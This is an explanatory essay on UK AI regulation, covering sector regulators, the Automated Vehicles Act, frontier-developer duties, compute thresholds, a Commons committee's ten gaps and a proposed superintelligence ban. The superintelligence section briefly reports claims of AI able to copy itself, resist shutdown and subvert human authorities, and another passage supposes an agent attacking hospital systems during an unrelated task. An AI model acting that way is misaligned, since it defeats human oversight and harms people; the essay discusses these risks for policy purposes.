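A regulator works out which principles matter in its field and which uses of AI they bear on, then applies them with its existing powers. For example, the Consumer Duty, enforced by the financial regulator, the FCA, requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and it applies whether a clerk or a model turns down a loan application. Regulators also publish guidance on how to comply, jointly if a business answers to several. Sometimes the principles conflict. A company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to test whether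 its software treats them fairly, but collecting it intrudes on their privacy, and the regulator has to decide which consideration matters more.

Ministers promised a register of AI risks across the economy and a central government team to look for risks that no regulator covered. If the team found a gap, the government could widen a regulator's remit or ask Parliament for a targeted law. The advantage is that Parliament legislates only after someone has identified a particular problem, and it does not need a legal definition of AI that new technology might soon make obsolete.

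The principles create no new powers. When the government explained the fifth principle, it said its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress, so an applicant can contest a decision only where existing law already allows it. Some regulators had also told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. The framework also relies on the search for gaps, but the AI minister's evidence suggests that nobody has carried it out across the whole system.

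UK Finance pointed out that regulated businesses have to record complaints and report failures, while businesses without a sector regulator often do not. A government that counts reported incidents may therefore conclude that AI causes the most trouble in finance and health, when it has simply collected better information about those sectors.

### Good AI Recruitment Limited

The white paper applies this framework to Good AI Recruitment Limited, its fictional supplier of software that shortlists job candidates. If the software had learned from past hiring decisions to rank women lower for engineering jobs, three public bodies could act.

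The data protection regulator, the ICO, could act because the software processes personal data. It can demand information, carry out a compulsory audit, order the company to stop using the data and impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Candidates also have a right to human review of some automated decisions. But the ICO would have to establish whether Good AI was a controller of the data or only a processor. *AI regulation in the UK*, a review by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the ICO found several suppliers wrongly calling themselves processors in voluntary audits of recruitment tools. Vague contracts helped them avoid responsibility. The ICO also found tools that guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity without a lawful basis.

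The equality regulator, the EHRC, could investigate Good AI or the employer for discrimination, order either to stop, or help a candidate bring a claim, but it cannot impose fines. It helped to fund a discrimination claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier who lost access to the app after facial recognition checks failed to match his photographs. He argued that the software was less accurate for black people, and Uber Eats paid him a settlement in 2024. The EHRC cannot fund such cases often, because its annual budget stayed at £17.1 million from 2016 to 2024.

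The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate could act if Good AI was supplying candidates as an agency does, rather than just licensing software. It could ask a tribunal to ban someone from running an agency for up to ten years. The inspectorate's work passed to a new Fair Work Agency in April 2026.

As well as covering bias and appeals, the joint guidance that the government expected from these bodies might specify what a company should tell its customers and how it should check its suppliers. Good AI could also follow published technical standards on transparency and bias. The government concluded that the company could develop and deploy its services responsibly by following the guidance.

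That is true of a company that wants to behave responsibly. But nobody has to approve a recruitment tool before it goes on sale, so a careless competitor could ignore the guidance and keep selling its software until a regulator audited it or a candidate sued. The government's example is also awkward because UK Finance listed recruitment as an important use of AI that has no clear sector regulator. The ICO and the EHRC can deal with parts of the problem, but neither supervises recruitment in the way the FCA supervises banks, which must report regularly and can lose their licences. The science department's March 2024 guide to responsible AI in recruitment is also voluntary.

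### What the regulators have done

Since 2025 ministers have wanted regulators to encourage AI at least as much as they restrain it. The law firm Bird & Bird contrasts the white paper, in which Sunak's government expected regulators to use their enforcement powers, with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, in which Labour urges them to promote innovation. The firm's review, which runs to early 2026, shows that regulators have mostly followed that advice. The competition regulator, the CMA, has been particularly active. The ICO, the FCA and Ofcom have mainly issued guidance, though the ICO and Ofcom have also taken some enforcement action.

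The FCA has gone furthest in reassuring the firms it regulates. In September 2025 it confirmed that it would not write special rules for AI. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, promised that the FCA would "not come after you every time something goes wrong" and would pursue only egregious failures that firms did not deal with. It also offers start-ups data and computing power for testing through a "supercharged sandbox", and its AI Live Testing scheme lets firms try out models in real conditions with the regulator's support. By early 2026 the FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI.

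The FCA's tone has since become more critical. In September 2026 it published observations on frontier AI and cyber resilience, though these created no new rules or expectations, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision of firms. It warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that enforcement may follow, because the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 companies. If failings were that widespread, the absence of fines was a poor guide to how well firms were using AI. Their detection also suggests that a supervisor with regular access to firms can find problems that no customer has complained about.

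The medicines regulator, the MHRA, can enforce legal requirements before a product reaches the market, a power the other regulators mostly lack. Software with a medical purpose is very likely to count as a medical device and so fall under these requirements. If the haulage company's hiring tool were a diagnostic tool, its maker would have to gather evidence of safety before selling it. But the rules date from 2002, and Bird & Bird found that no binding update had yet addressed AI. The MHRA has proposed moving some software out of the lowest risk class, in which manufacturers largely certify their own products. It also runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, which uses real products to find where current methods of proving compliance fail. A national commission began taking evidence on healthcare AI in December 2025.

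Regulators also vary widely in size and skill. The CMA has a data and technology unit of 80 people, while Bird & Bird says other regulators lack the resources and technical expertise to deal with AI meaningfully. The government's research for the white paper found possible gaps in many regulators' technical knowledge and in their understanding of how several sets of rules could apply to one use of AI. It suggested a shared pool of experts, which UK Finance supported. A specialist regulator may know hospitals or energy networks well but be unable to tell whether a supplier's account of its model is plausible.

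Critics and defenders interviewed for Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* disagree about whether this matters. Fraser Raleigh of the consultancy SEC Newgate thought the approach had not held back adoption, mainly because the government had used existing watchdogs rather than writing a single law for everything. Jane Smith of the software company ThoughtSpot saw little incentive for businesses to follow principles without legal sanctions. Both could be right, since businesses may be adopting AI quickly partly because regulators rarely penalise them for it. Smith's criticism applies to the white paper's five principles rather than to existing law, since a company that breaches the Equality Act can be taken to a tribunal whether or not it follows the principles.

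### The AI Growth Lab

Some supporters of use-based regulation think that existing rules are more often too strict than too weak. A rule written for human workers can prevent a company from using AI, even when the AI would be safer. In October 2025 the government proposed an AI Growth Lab to address this problem. Companies in fields such as healthcare, transport and professional services would test products under supervision while the government or a regulator temporarily relaxed particular rules. If a trial went well, the change could become permanent. Ministers said that they would not allow the lab to relax rules on consumer protection, safety, workers' rights or intellectual property.

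The lab would go further than an ordinary sandbox, which cannot change the law, and it would cover several sectors at once. The technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in November 2025 that it would be a way for regulators to collaborate on a fast-changing technology. Labour's Regulators (Growth Objective) Bill is part of the same programme.

Some evidence suggests that sandboxes help businesses. The government reported in the white paper that the FCA's sandbox had worked with more than 800 companies and brought their products to market an estimated 40% faster on average. This measures speed, not whether the products were safe or useful. The lab could produce better evidence, because companies will apply when a rule obstructs them, and a trial that went badly would be a reason to keep that rule. But they have little reason to apply when a rule that should protect the public is missing,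 so the lab will find unnecessary rules but not missing ones.

### Where Parliament has legislated for a use

Self-driving vehicles are the clearest example of the framework's last step, in which the government finds a gap and Parliament fills it. Britain had kept its roads safe largely by licensing human drivers, and the government acknowledged in the white paper that this would not work once software did the driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore sets out who is responsible when no person is driving.

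Before a vehicle can drive itself legally, the government must authorise it, and a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and must show that it has the money and competence to meet that responsibility. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself but must take over when the vehicle signals, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees the journey. The safety standard must be at least that of "careful and competent human drivers". Regulators can fine a company or suspend its authorisation, and a company that hides safety information may commit a crime.

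So an application-level law can place duties on a developer, in this case because the developer has built its system for one known purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model could not easily make an equivalent promise about every use. Legislating for one use at a time can also be slow. The Law Commissions began their review in 2018 and reported in 2022, Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the government planned to have it fully working in the second half of 2027. If each important use of AI took a similar nine years, many would lack specific rules for a long time.

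Parliament has moved faster against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate image of someone without consent, even if the image is fake. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence, from February 2026, to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. These laws punish the person who makes or shares the image, whichever model produced it. This is the simplest form of use-based regulation, but the police must find each offender, and a popular app can serve thousands of them. In December 2025 ministers announced that they would also ban "nudification" tools, apps that digitally undress people in photographs. This would still be an application-level rule, because it covers tools built for one harmful purpose, but it would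 apply further up the supply chain.

In November 2025 Ofcom used the Online Safety Act to fine one such company, Itai Tech Ltd, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages on its nudification site. The age-check rule is meant to keep children away from pornography, so the fine did not address the use of the site to make fake nude images of people without their consent.

Chatbots have exposed a more serious gap. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for search engines and services where people share material with one another. Ofcom says the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things falls outside the Act, even if it encourages a teenager to self-harm.

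The limits became obvious in January 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where many of the images appeared. The following month it explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's stand-alone service, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. The same model could produce the same picture on both services, but Parliament had anticipated only one of these uses. Ministers responded by asking for powers to bring more chatbots under the Act.

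### Which regulators can reach a developer

The usual objection to relying on sector regulators is that they cannot reach developers. The government accepted in February 2024 that many could struggle to do so, and UK Finance had already warned that regulators may have no power to make AI suppliers disclose information. A bank must then satisfy the FCA about a model whose developer can refuse to answer the bank's questions. Smaller firms have even less bargaining power with developers.

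Some regulators can nevertheless deal with developers directly. The ICO can when training a model involves personal data. For 2025 and 2026, it planned to obtain assurances from foundation model developers that they safeguard this data, and to take action if unlawful training caused harm. In February 2026 it opened an investigation into X over the Grok images, and also into xAI, which Ofcom could not fully investigate. But because the ICO's powers concern personal data, they would be of little use against a model that had learned from chemistry textbooks to give excellent advice on making a weapon.

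The CMA can examine mergers and partnerships involving developers. It has opened five such investigations since December 2023, into Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, Mistral AI and Inflection AI, and into investments in Anthropic by Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Bird & Bird, the CMA concluded in four of them that it had no jurisdiction to go further. It took 15 months to decide that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. It had jurisdiction over the Inflection deal because Microsoft had taken on the start-up's staff and know-how, but it found no serious threat to competition and cleared the deal. Parliament has since widened the merger tests, and Bird & Bird think the new ones might have covered Amazon's investment.

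The CMA also has newer powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It can give a large company "strategic market status" in a digital activity where the company has substantial and entrenched market power, and can then impose rules on its conduct. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search. The decision covered the AI-written summaries in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their material out of those summaries. Google is a frontier developer, but the regime applies to it because it dominates search, not because it trains frontier models. The regime would not cover a developer without entrenched market power, however dangerous its model was.

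Financial regulators have the power that looks most like oversight of the supply chain. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then supervise the supplier directly, even though it is not a financial company. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, these regulators can require the supplier to test how it would cope with disruption, report incidents to them and to affected customers, and submit to reviews by outside experts.

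The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to nobody for eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a cloud failure affected many financial firms in October 2025, and three months later the Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

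In July 2026 the Treasury designated its first four critical third parties, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three providers of payments and other financial technology, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do develop general-purpose models, but the Treasury designated their cloud subsidiaries as providers of services that banks depend on.

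Even a designated developer would have limited duties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of the services a supplier provides to British financial firms. Regulators could ask the supplier of a widely used model what had gone wrong if an outage stopped banks from processing payments. The regime would not help if the model kept running but turned down loan applications from women, and the FCA would have to pursue each bank separately. The Treasury also expects to designate only a small number of suppliers. Bailey acknowledged that some important technology companies might not meet the threshold, in which case banks and insurers would have to manage the risk themselves.

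A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If many banks rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Mills (2026) warns of this kind of correlated behaviour across the system in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance commissioned by the FCA's board. Each bank could pass its own checks without anyone noticing the problem. Mills considers the overall regulatory framework sound, and none of the firms he consulted wanted to change the rules that make senior managers personally accountable. But he wants regulators to monitor shared models and infrastructure as well as individual firms.

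Mills also found that about 26% of the British adults surveyed trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise that the usual routes to compensation do not apply. A human adviser needs the FCA's authorisation to recommend an investment, but a chatbot used for the same purpose may not, because the rules apply to legally defined activities. *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Mills's view that Britain should consider whether to regulate general-purpose models as they come to influence people's financial decisions.

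The FCA agreed to review the boundary of its powers within three to six months of Mills's report in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), but the Treasury and Parliament would have to move that boundary. If they did, OpenAI could owe a financial adviser's duties to someone who asked ChatGPT where to put her pension. That would regulate a use, and it would bind a developer without any law on general-purpose models. The duties would not apply if she asked about a lump in her neck, which would be a question for the MHRA, or about her rejected job application, which no sector regulator covers.

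## The case for regulating the developers of the most capable models

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman accept much of the case for regulating uses. They would keep existing regulators in charge of most AI and update equality law to deal with automated decisions. But they would also create a regulator for the developers of the most advanced models, because those companies have knowledge of their models, and ways to change them, that nobody else has.

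### What a developer can do that other companies cannot

As in the hiring example, a developer understands its model better than the businesses that build on it, and can act on what it learns. Ritchie and colleagues give the examples of adjusting the training data and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the model behind the Leeds hiring tool has learned to mark down career breaks. The Leeds firm can hide dates from the model or tell it to ignore gaps, and one of these might work. But if forty other firms have built hiring tools on the same model, each has to discover the fault and work around it itself, whereas the developer could correct the model once for all of them.

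This is less true of open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can train them further. That helps a firm remove a bias, but it also helps a criminal remove the model's refusals.

Ritchie and colleagues add an argument they admit is more speculative. Few companies can afford to compete with the leading developers, so much of the economy may come to depend on a handful of models, and a fault in one could cause failures in many places at once. They compare the developers to the largest banks, which the state supervises directly for similar reasons. Mills worries about the same problem on a smaller scale, among lenders that share a model.

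The case for regulating developers matters most when people can use a model to cause harm without going through a supervised business, as criminals can. The developer is then one of the few companies that can refuse a request. Frontier models will also often be the first to acquire dangerous abilities, so a regulator watching a few developers would see new dangers early. Its view would soon become incomplete, though, because cheaper models from other companies tend to catch up.

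Ng wanted the law to deal with applications instead of models. Ritchie and colleagues reply that governments routinely regulate the same product at several stages. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, a doctor has to prescribe it properly, and the patient may not sell it on. An aircraft manufacturer has to meet design standards, the airline has to maintain the aircraft, and the pilot has to fly it competently. They also point out that electricity, which AI is often compared to, is heavily regulated.

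These examples answer Ng's objection in principle, but they offer limited guidance on how to regulate a model. A drug company tests a medicine on patients with a particular illness, and the regulator weighs the benefit to those patients against the side effects. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. Testers can look for specific dangers, such as help with weapons, but no trial could cover everything that millions of users might do with it. Aircraft certification draws on decades of engineering experience, whereas AISI has told ministers that nobody can yet prove safety methods will work on more powerful systems. Banking is probably a better comparison. A bank's supervisor examines how the bank manages its risks rather than approving each loan, and a regulator could examine a developer in much the same way.

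The AI minister's standard reply is that most AI does not need this kind of supervision. In April 2026 an MP or peer asked about independent safety assessments before anyone develops systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use, according to the exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Ritchie and his co-authors would agree, but the question was about the small remainder.

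### Three duties and a separate regulator

Ritchie and colleagues propose three duties for developers of these models. The safety duty would prohibit a company from imposing intolerable risks on society when it develops or deploys a model, so it would apply before anyone outside the company had used the model. The cybersecurity duty would require measures against theft. A thief who copied a model's parameters could run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, so a theft would have much the same effect as an unauthorised open-weight release. The transparency duty would require developers to give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their models. The Leeds firm might then learn about a known weakness before it sold its tool.

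The regulator would set out what a developer has to achieve and let the company choose how. For example, it might require a developer to prevent the theft of a model's parameters without specifying the software or the number of staff who may have access. A more detailed rule could become useless as soon as attackers changed their methods. The drawback of this flexibility is uncertainty, particularly over what "intolerable" means. Some developers have already defined risks they would not accept and set up procedures to avoid them. Unless the regulator had its own definition of an intolerable risk, it would end up enforcing each company's.

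Much of the proposal would turn existing promises into law. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them and decide what to do if a model exceeded them. Ritchie and colleagues want British rules to build on these commitments and on the EU's requirements, so that most of the companies would only have to do what they had already agreed to. The law would let a regulator act when a company broke its promise, and would stop a company from dropping the promise when a competitor got ahead.

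The proposal would keep AISI separate from the new regulator, as a source of expertise within government like the National Cyber Security Centre. Companies might be less willing to work with AISI's researchers if those researchers could also punish them. The regulator would need expert staff and the power to supervise companies and take enforcement action, but it would oversee only a few of them. According to Hansard, Lord Harper, who served in the Conservative government that produced the white paper, told the Lords in June 2026 that he did not support "a single AI regulator" and preferred existing regulators to apply a set of principles. His objection applies more to a regulator for all AI than to one that would let the FCA and the ICO keep their current roles.

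In September 2024, ten months before Ritchie and his co-authors published their proposal, the Tony Blair Institute had gathered people from industry, universities and civil society to advise on the bill that Labour was then drafting. Like that proposal, the institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) supports binding duties on frontier developers and opposes making AISI a regulator. But its contributors wanted a first Act to do less. They thought frontier models at that time posed too little biological, cyber and national security risk to justify restrictive rules. They valued a law mainly for what the government could learn from it. Well-resourced developers would have to manage and report risks, and the government would use what it learned to improve the science of testing and prepare for later models.

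The contributors disagreed on when to create a new regulator, and some were willing to leave it to a second bill, perhaps with ministers holding interim powers. They agreed that AISI should become independent by statute. Ministers had once intended the same for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body, but never did it, and the Tony Blair Institute thought this had made the centre less effective. AISI would develop standards and share its findings with sector regulators, while a market of private auditors might do much of the routine testing.

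The contributors also thought a narrow frontier bill would be justified only if the government strengthened existing regulators at the same time, since many risks depend on how a company builds a model into a product and who uses it. The government had allocated £10 million to improve regulators' skills, compared with £400 million up to the end of the decade for AISI's work on understanding models.

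### Working out whether a threshold covers a model

A law for frontier developers needs a test that tells a company whether it is covered, preferably before the company has spent the money. Training compute is attractive for this purpose because a developer can estimate it in advance. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

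Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above 10²⁵, the threshold the EU's AI Act uses to identify the most powerful general-purpose models, but below 10²⁶, one of three possible thresholds that Ritchie and colleagues suggest. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to cross the higher threshold.

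A law using this calculation would have to specify which parameters to count. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If our model used a tenth of its parameters, or 40 billion, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and the model would fall below both thresholds.

Thresholds also become outdated quickly. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind the most capable models was growing fourfold each year. If our invented model were the largest in the world today, at that rate the largest would use about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year and 5.8 × 10²⁶ in two. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover nobody at first but soon every leading developer, and smaller companies too as chips became cheaper.

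A threshold set within a factor of ten of the largest model would avoid this problem, but after two years it would cover only models trained with more than 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Our model would no longer be covered, although it could still do everything that worried the regulator when it was new. The remaining option is to cover only models that use more compute than any released so far. But if one company released a record-breaking model, a rival could then train another almost as large without being covered.

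Compute is also an unreliable measure of what a model can do. Researchers keep getting better results from the same amount of training, and some models improve when they work on a question for longer, which uses compute after training has finished. Scientists also train some specialised models on biological sequences to help design vaccines and treatments, and some experts fear that these models could help someone identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic. A compute threshold high enough to exempt small developers would probably exempt most of these models too. Ritchie and colleagues deal with them separately, through risk assessments, voluntary guidelines and possibly tighter controls on ordering DNA.

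The Tony Blair Institute would leave the numbers out of the Act and let a government department or an expert body set them, which would at least make them easier to change. The law could instead use a capability test and cover any model, whatever its size, that can do something like break into a well-defended computer network. This would match the rule more closely to the danger, but a developer would not know whether it was covered until it had trained and tested the model, and it would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

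The two methods work better together. Regulators could use compute to decide which developers have to test their models, then use the results to decide which models face further duties. Ritchie et al. expect regulators will have to supplement compute in some such way, and suggest also considering a model's training data and number of users.

### Rules that attach to the company

Labour's manifesto pledge referred to a handful of companies, and the Tony Blair Institute wanted the first bill to cover well-resourced developers. Neither specified how to identify these companies. Parliament could, for instance, set a threshold for a company's annual spending on AI research and training, and let ministers revise it.

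The developer in California might release our hypothetical model in March, improve it every month and use an unreleased successor to write much of the company's software. If British law applied only to released models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the regulator might have no reason to inspect the company. Under a company-based rule, the regulator could ask who may copy the parameters, who has the authority to stop a training run and what happens to an engineer who reports a problem. The answers depend on how the company is run, and they would matter just as much if its latest model fell slightly below the threshold.

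Company-based rules would not cover some cases that model-based rules would. A small firm could take an open-weight model, train it further on dangerous material and publish the result without spending much. A large firm might move its research into a subsidiary, although the law could keep such a firm covered by counting the whole group's spending. Most of what a large developer does is harmless, and applying the same duties to its spam filter as to its best model would be wasteful. Parliament could use both kinds of rule, applying security and whistleblowing duties to the whole company and testing duties to particular models.

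### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the most detailed recent case in Parliament for regulating developers. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, is the first report of a long inquiry. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's opening hearing on 13 October, where former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they had left because of safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning AISI and government officials. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

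The committee thinks highly of AISI but does not think that Britain should have to rely on developers' goodwill. Under the voluntary arrangement, AISI has no guarantee that it will see a new model before release or hear about an incident. Nor does anyone have to act if AISI considers a model dangerous and its developer disagrees. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps:

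1. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to examine frontier models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify what developers claim about safety.
4. Controls on training, internal deployment and containment are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
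7. Public authorities lack the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

Several of these gaps have to be filled together. If officials could examine a model but not stop its release, they might discover a serious danger and only be able to ask the developer to reconsider. A power to stop releases would need a definition of unacceptable risk, or a court might find a decision to use it arbitrary. Incident reports would be more trustworthy if employees could safely reveal what their company had left out.

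The second, third, sixth and seventh gaps on the list could be a starting point for designing a regulator. They correspond to powers to examine a model, have its developer's claims checked, receive incident reports and order a halt.

The first gap may be the hardest to fill. Developers currently decide how much risk is too much. In the committee's view, that decision should ultimately rest with the government, which answers to Parliament, and the government should take advice from researchers and industry. Agreeing with this principle is much easier than defining unacceptable risk. Ministers would have to decide, for example, how large an increase in the risk of a serious cyberattack they would accept in return for a model that helps doctors and programmers. Nobody can measure either the risk or the benefit with much confidence, but if the government does not decide, the companies will continue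 to do so.

The committee's list partly overlaps with the three duties that Ritchie and colleagues propose. Their safety and transparency duties would deal with much of the third, fourth, fifth and sixth gaps. The committee gives more attention to whistleblowers and to people who have already been harmed, but none of its ten headings mentions model theft, for which Ritchie and colleagues propose a separate duty.

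The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does not expect rules on developers to be enough by themselves. It thinks that five approaches may be necessary, and that each has limits if the government pursues it alone:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm;
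- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

A law aimed at a specific risk can give clear instructions, but somebody has to identify the risk first. A general duty on developers to prevent harm would also cover risks that nobody had listed. British employers already have a similar duty to keep their workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors and courts have had decades to work out what that means. Developers would have no such decisions to consult at first. Criminal penalties for misuse would deal with a person who asks a model to attack a hospital's computers, but not with an AI agent that does so while pursuing some other task. The committee wants the government to publish a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

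Byrne questioned Burnham on the subject at the Liaison Committee on 30 November and published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne told the prime minister that the four principles behind the proposed Manchester Compact echoed many of those in his committee's report. Burnham went a little further than his office's announcement by suggesting that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". He also said that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, and that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic.

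Byrne asked whether the companies would really accept the principles. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The redactions illustrate the third gap, since an evaluator who works by agreement may have to let the developer decide what the public can read.

The government and the committee now describe the problem in similar terms, but the Business Secretary's refusal to require independent testing would leave the third gap open.

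### A ban on superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a much more restrictive proposal, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban certain AI systems. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the ban would apply to systems that could seriously damage Britain's security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible for it. The bill would also impose monitoring and restrict the development of precursors. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

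Sobel told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He described such AI as able to improve and copy itself and to resist being shut down.

The definition concerns what a system can do, so it would not become outdated as a compute threshold does, but it would be very difficult to enforce directly. By the time prosecutors could prove that a system was able to subvert the authorities, they might no longer be able to prosecute anyone. In practice, the ban would therefore depend on the rules about precursors, which are hard to define. A model that writes excellent software is a valuable commercial product, but it could also be a step towards a system that improves itself. The definition of precursors could be so narrow that it applies to nobody, or so broad that it stops all frontier development in Britain.

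LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had argued for a similar law the previous December, with AISI as the regulator, the role the Tony Blair Institute most wanted it to avoid. A ban would need inspectors who could recognise dangerous research early, and AISI has more of that expertise than any other British public body. But developers would have little reason to talk openly to researchers whose findings could send them to prison.

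Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Without the government's support, the bill is very unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons also report that ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere, and that US senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a similar bill, which seemed unlikely to succeed under the Trump administration.

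Sobel's bill is closer to the moderate proposals than it first appears. If he is right that nobody can control a superintelligent system, then developing one would surely pose an intolerable risk to society, and the safety duty that Ritchie and colleagues propose would forbid it too. The main difference is that Sobel wants Parliament to reach this conclusion in advance, while Ritchie and colleagues would let a regulator decide based on the evidence about a particular model.

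### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

Critics have argued since 2023 that frontier regulation would concentrate power in a few companies. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can, and they can also influence the rules. When the Lords debated their committee's report on large language models, one speaker warned of "rent seeking by the big players", which might lobby for regulations that benefited them at other companies' expense (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*).

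The direct cost of compliance seems a minor problem if the threshold is high. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs £2 an hour to rent. Training our invented model would then take about 25 million chip-hours and cost £50 million, excluding staff and data. If compliance cost another £2 million, that would add 4%. The Leeds firm would pay nothing, because it does not train frontier models. But if the price of computing fell by three-quarters and the threshold stayed the same, the same training run would cost £12.5 million and compliance would add 16%. An outdated threshold could therefore impose the burden that critics fear, which is another reason to keep the number out of the Act.

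Developers' influence over the rules is a more serious concern. Ritchie and colleagues want to build on what companies already do, because this makes the rules cheaper and easier to accept, but it also means that today's leading developers would largely have written them. A new company with a different and possibly better way of managing risk might have to copy its rivals' procedures to satisfy the regulator. Principles that leave the method open reduce this danger if the regulator has enough expertise to recognise a good alternative. The Tony Blair Institute advised against simply writing the voluntary commitments into an Act, partly because some would be hard to turn into legal requirements.

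Open-weight developers have the best reason to worry about a strict safety duty. They cannot correct or recall the copies people have downloaded, so the duty might effectively prohibit open release while their closed competitors carried on. The Tony Blair Institute considered the effects of open release positive up to 2024 and wanted a high standard of evidence for any restriction. Rules that treat irreversible release differently would probably strengthen closed developers somewhat. That may be acceptable for a model that gives real help with biological weapons, but it is not for one that writes slightly better marketing emails.

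### How speculative the risks are

Another criticism is that frontier regulation directs effort towards national security risks that may never materialise. This was a reasonable criticism in 2024. Ritchie and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models of GPT-4's generation, released in 2023, could slightly help an amateur carry out a biological attack but did not help an expert. In *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing from October, Rough (2026) still finds disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

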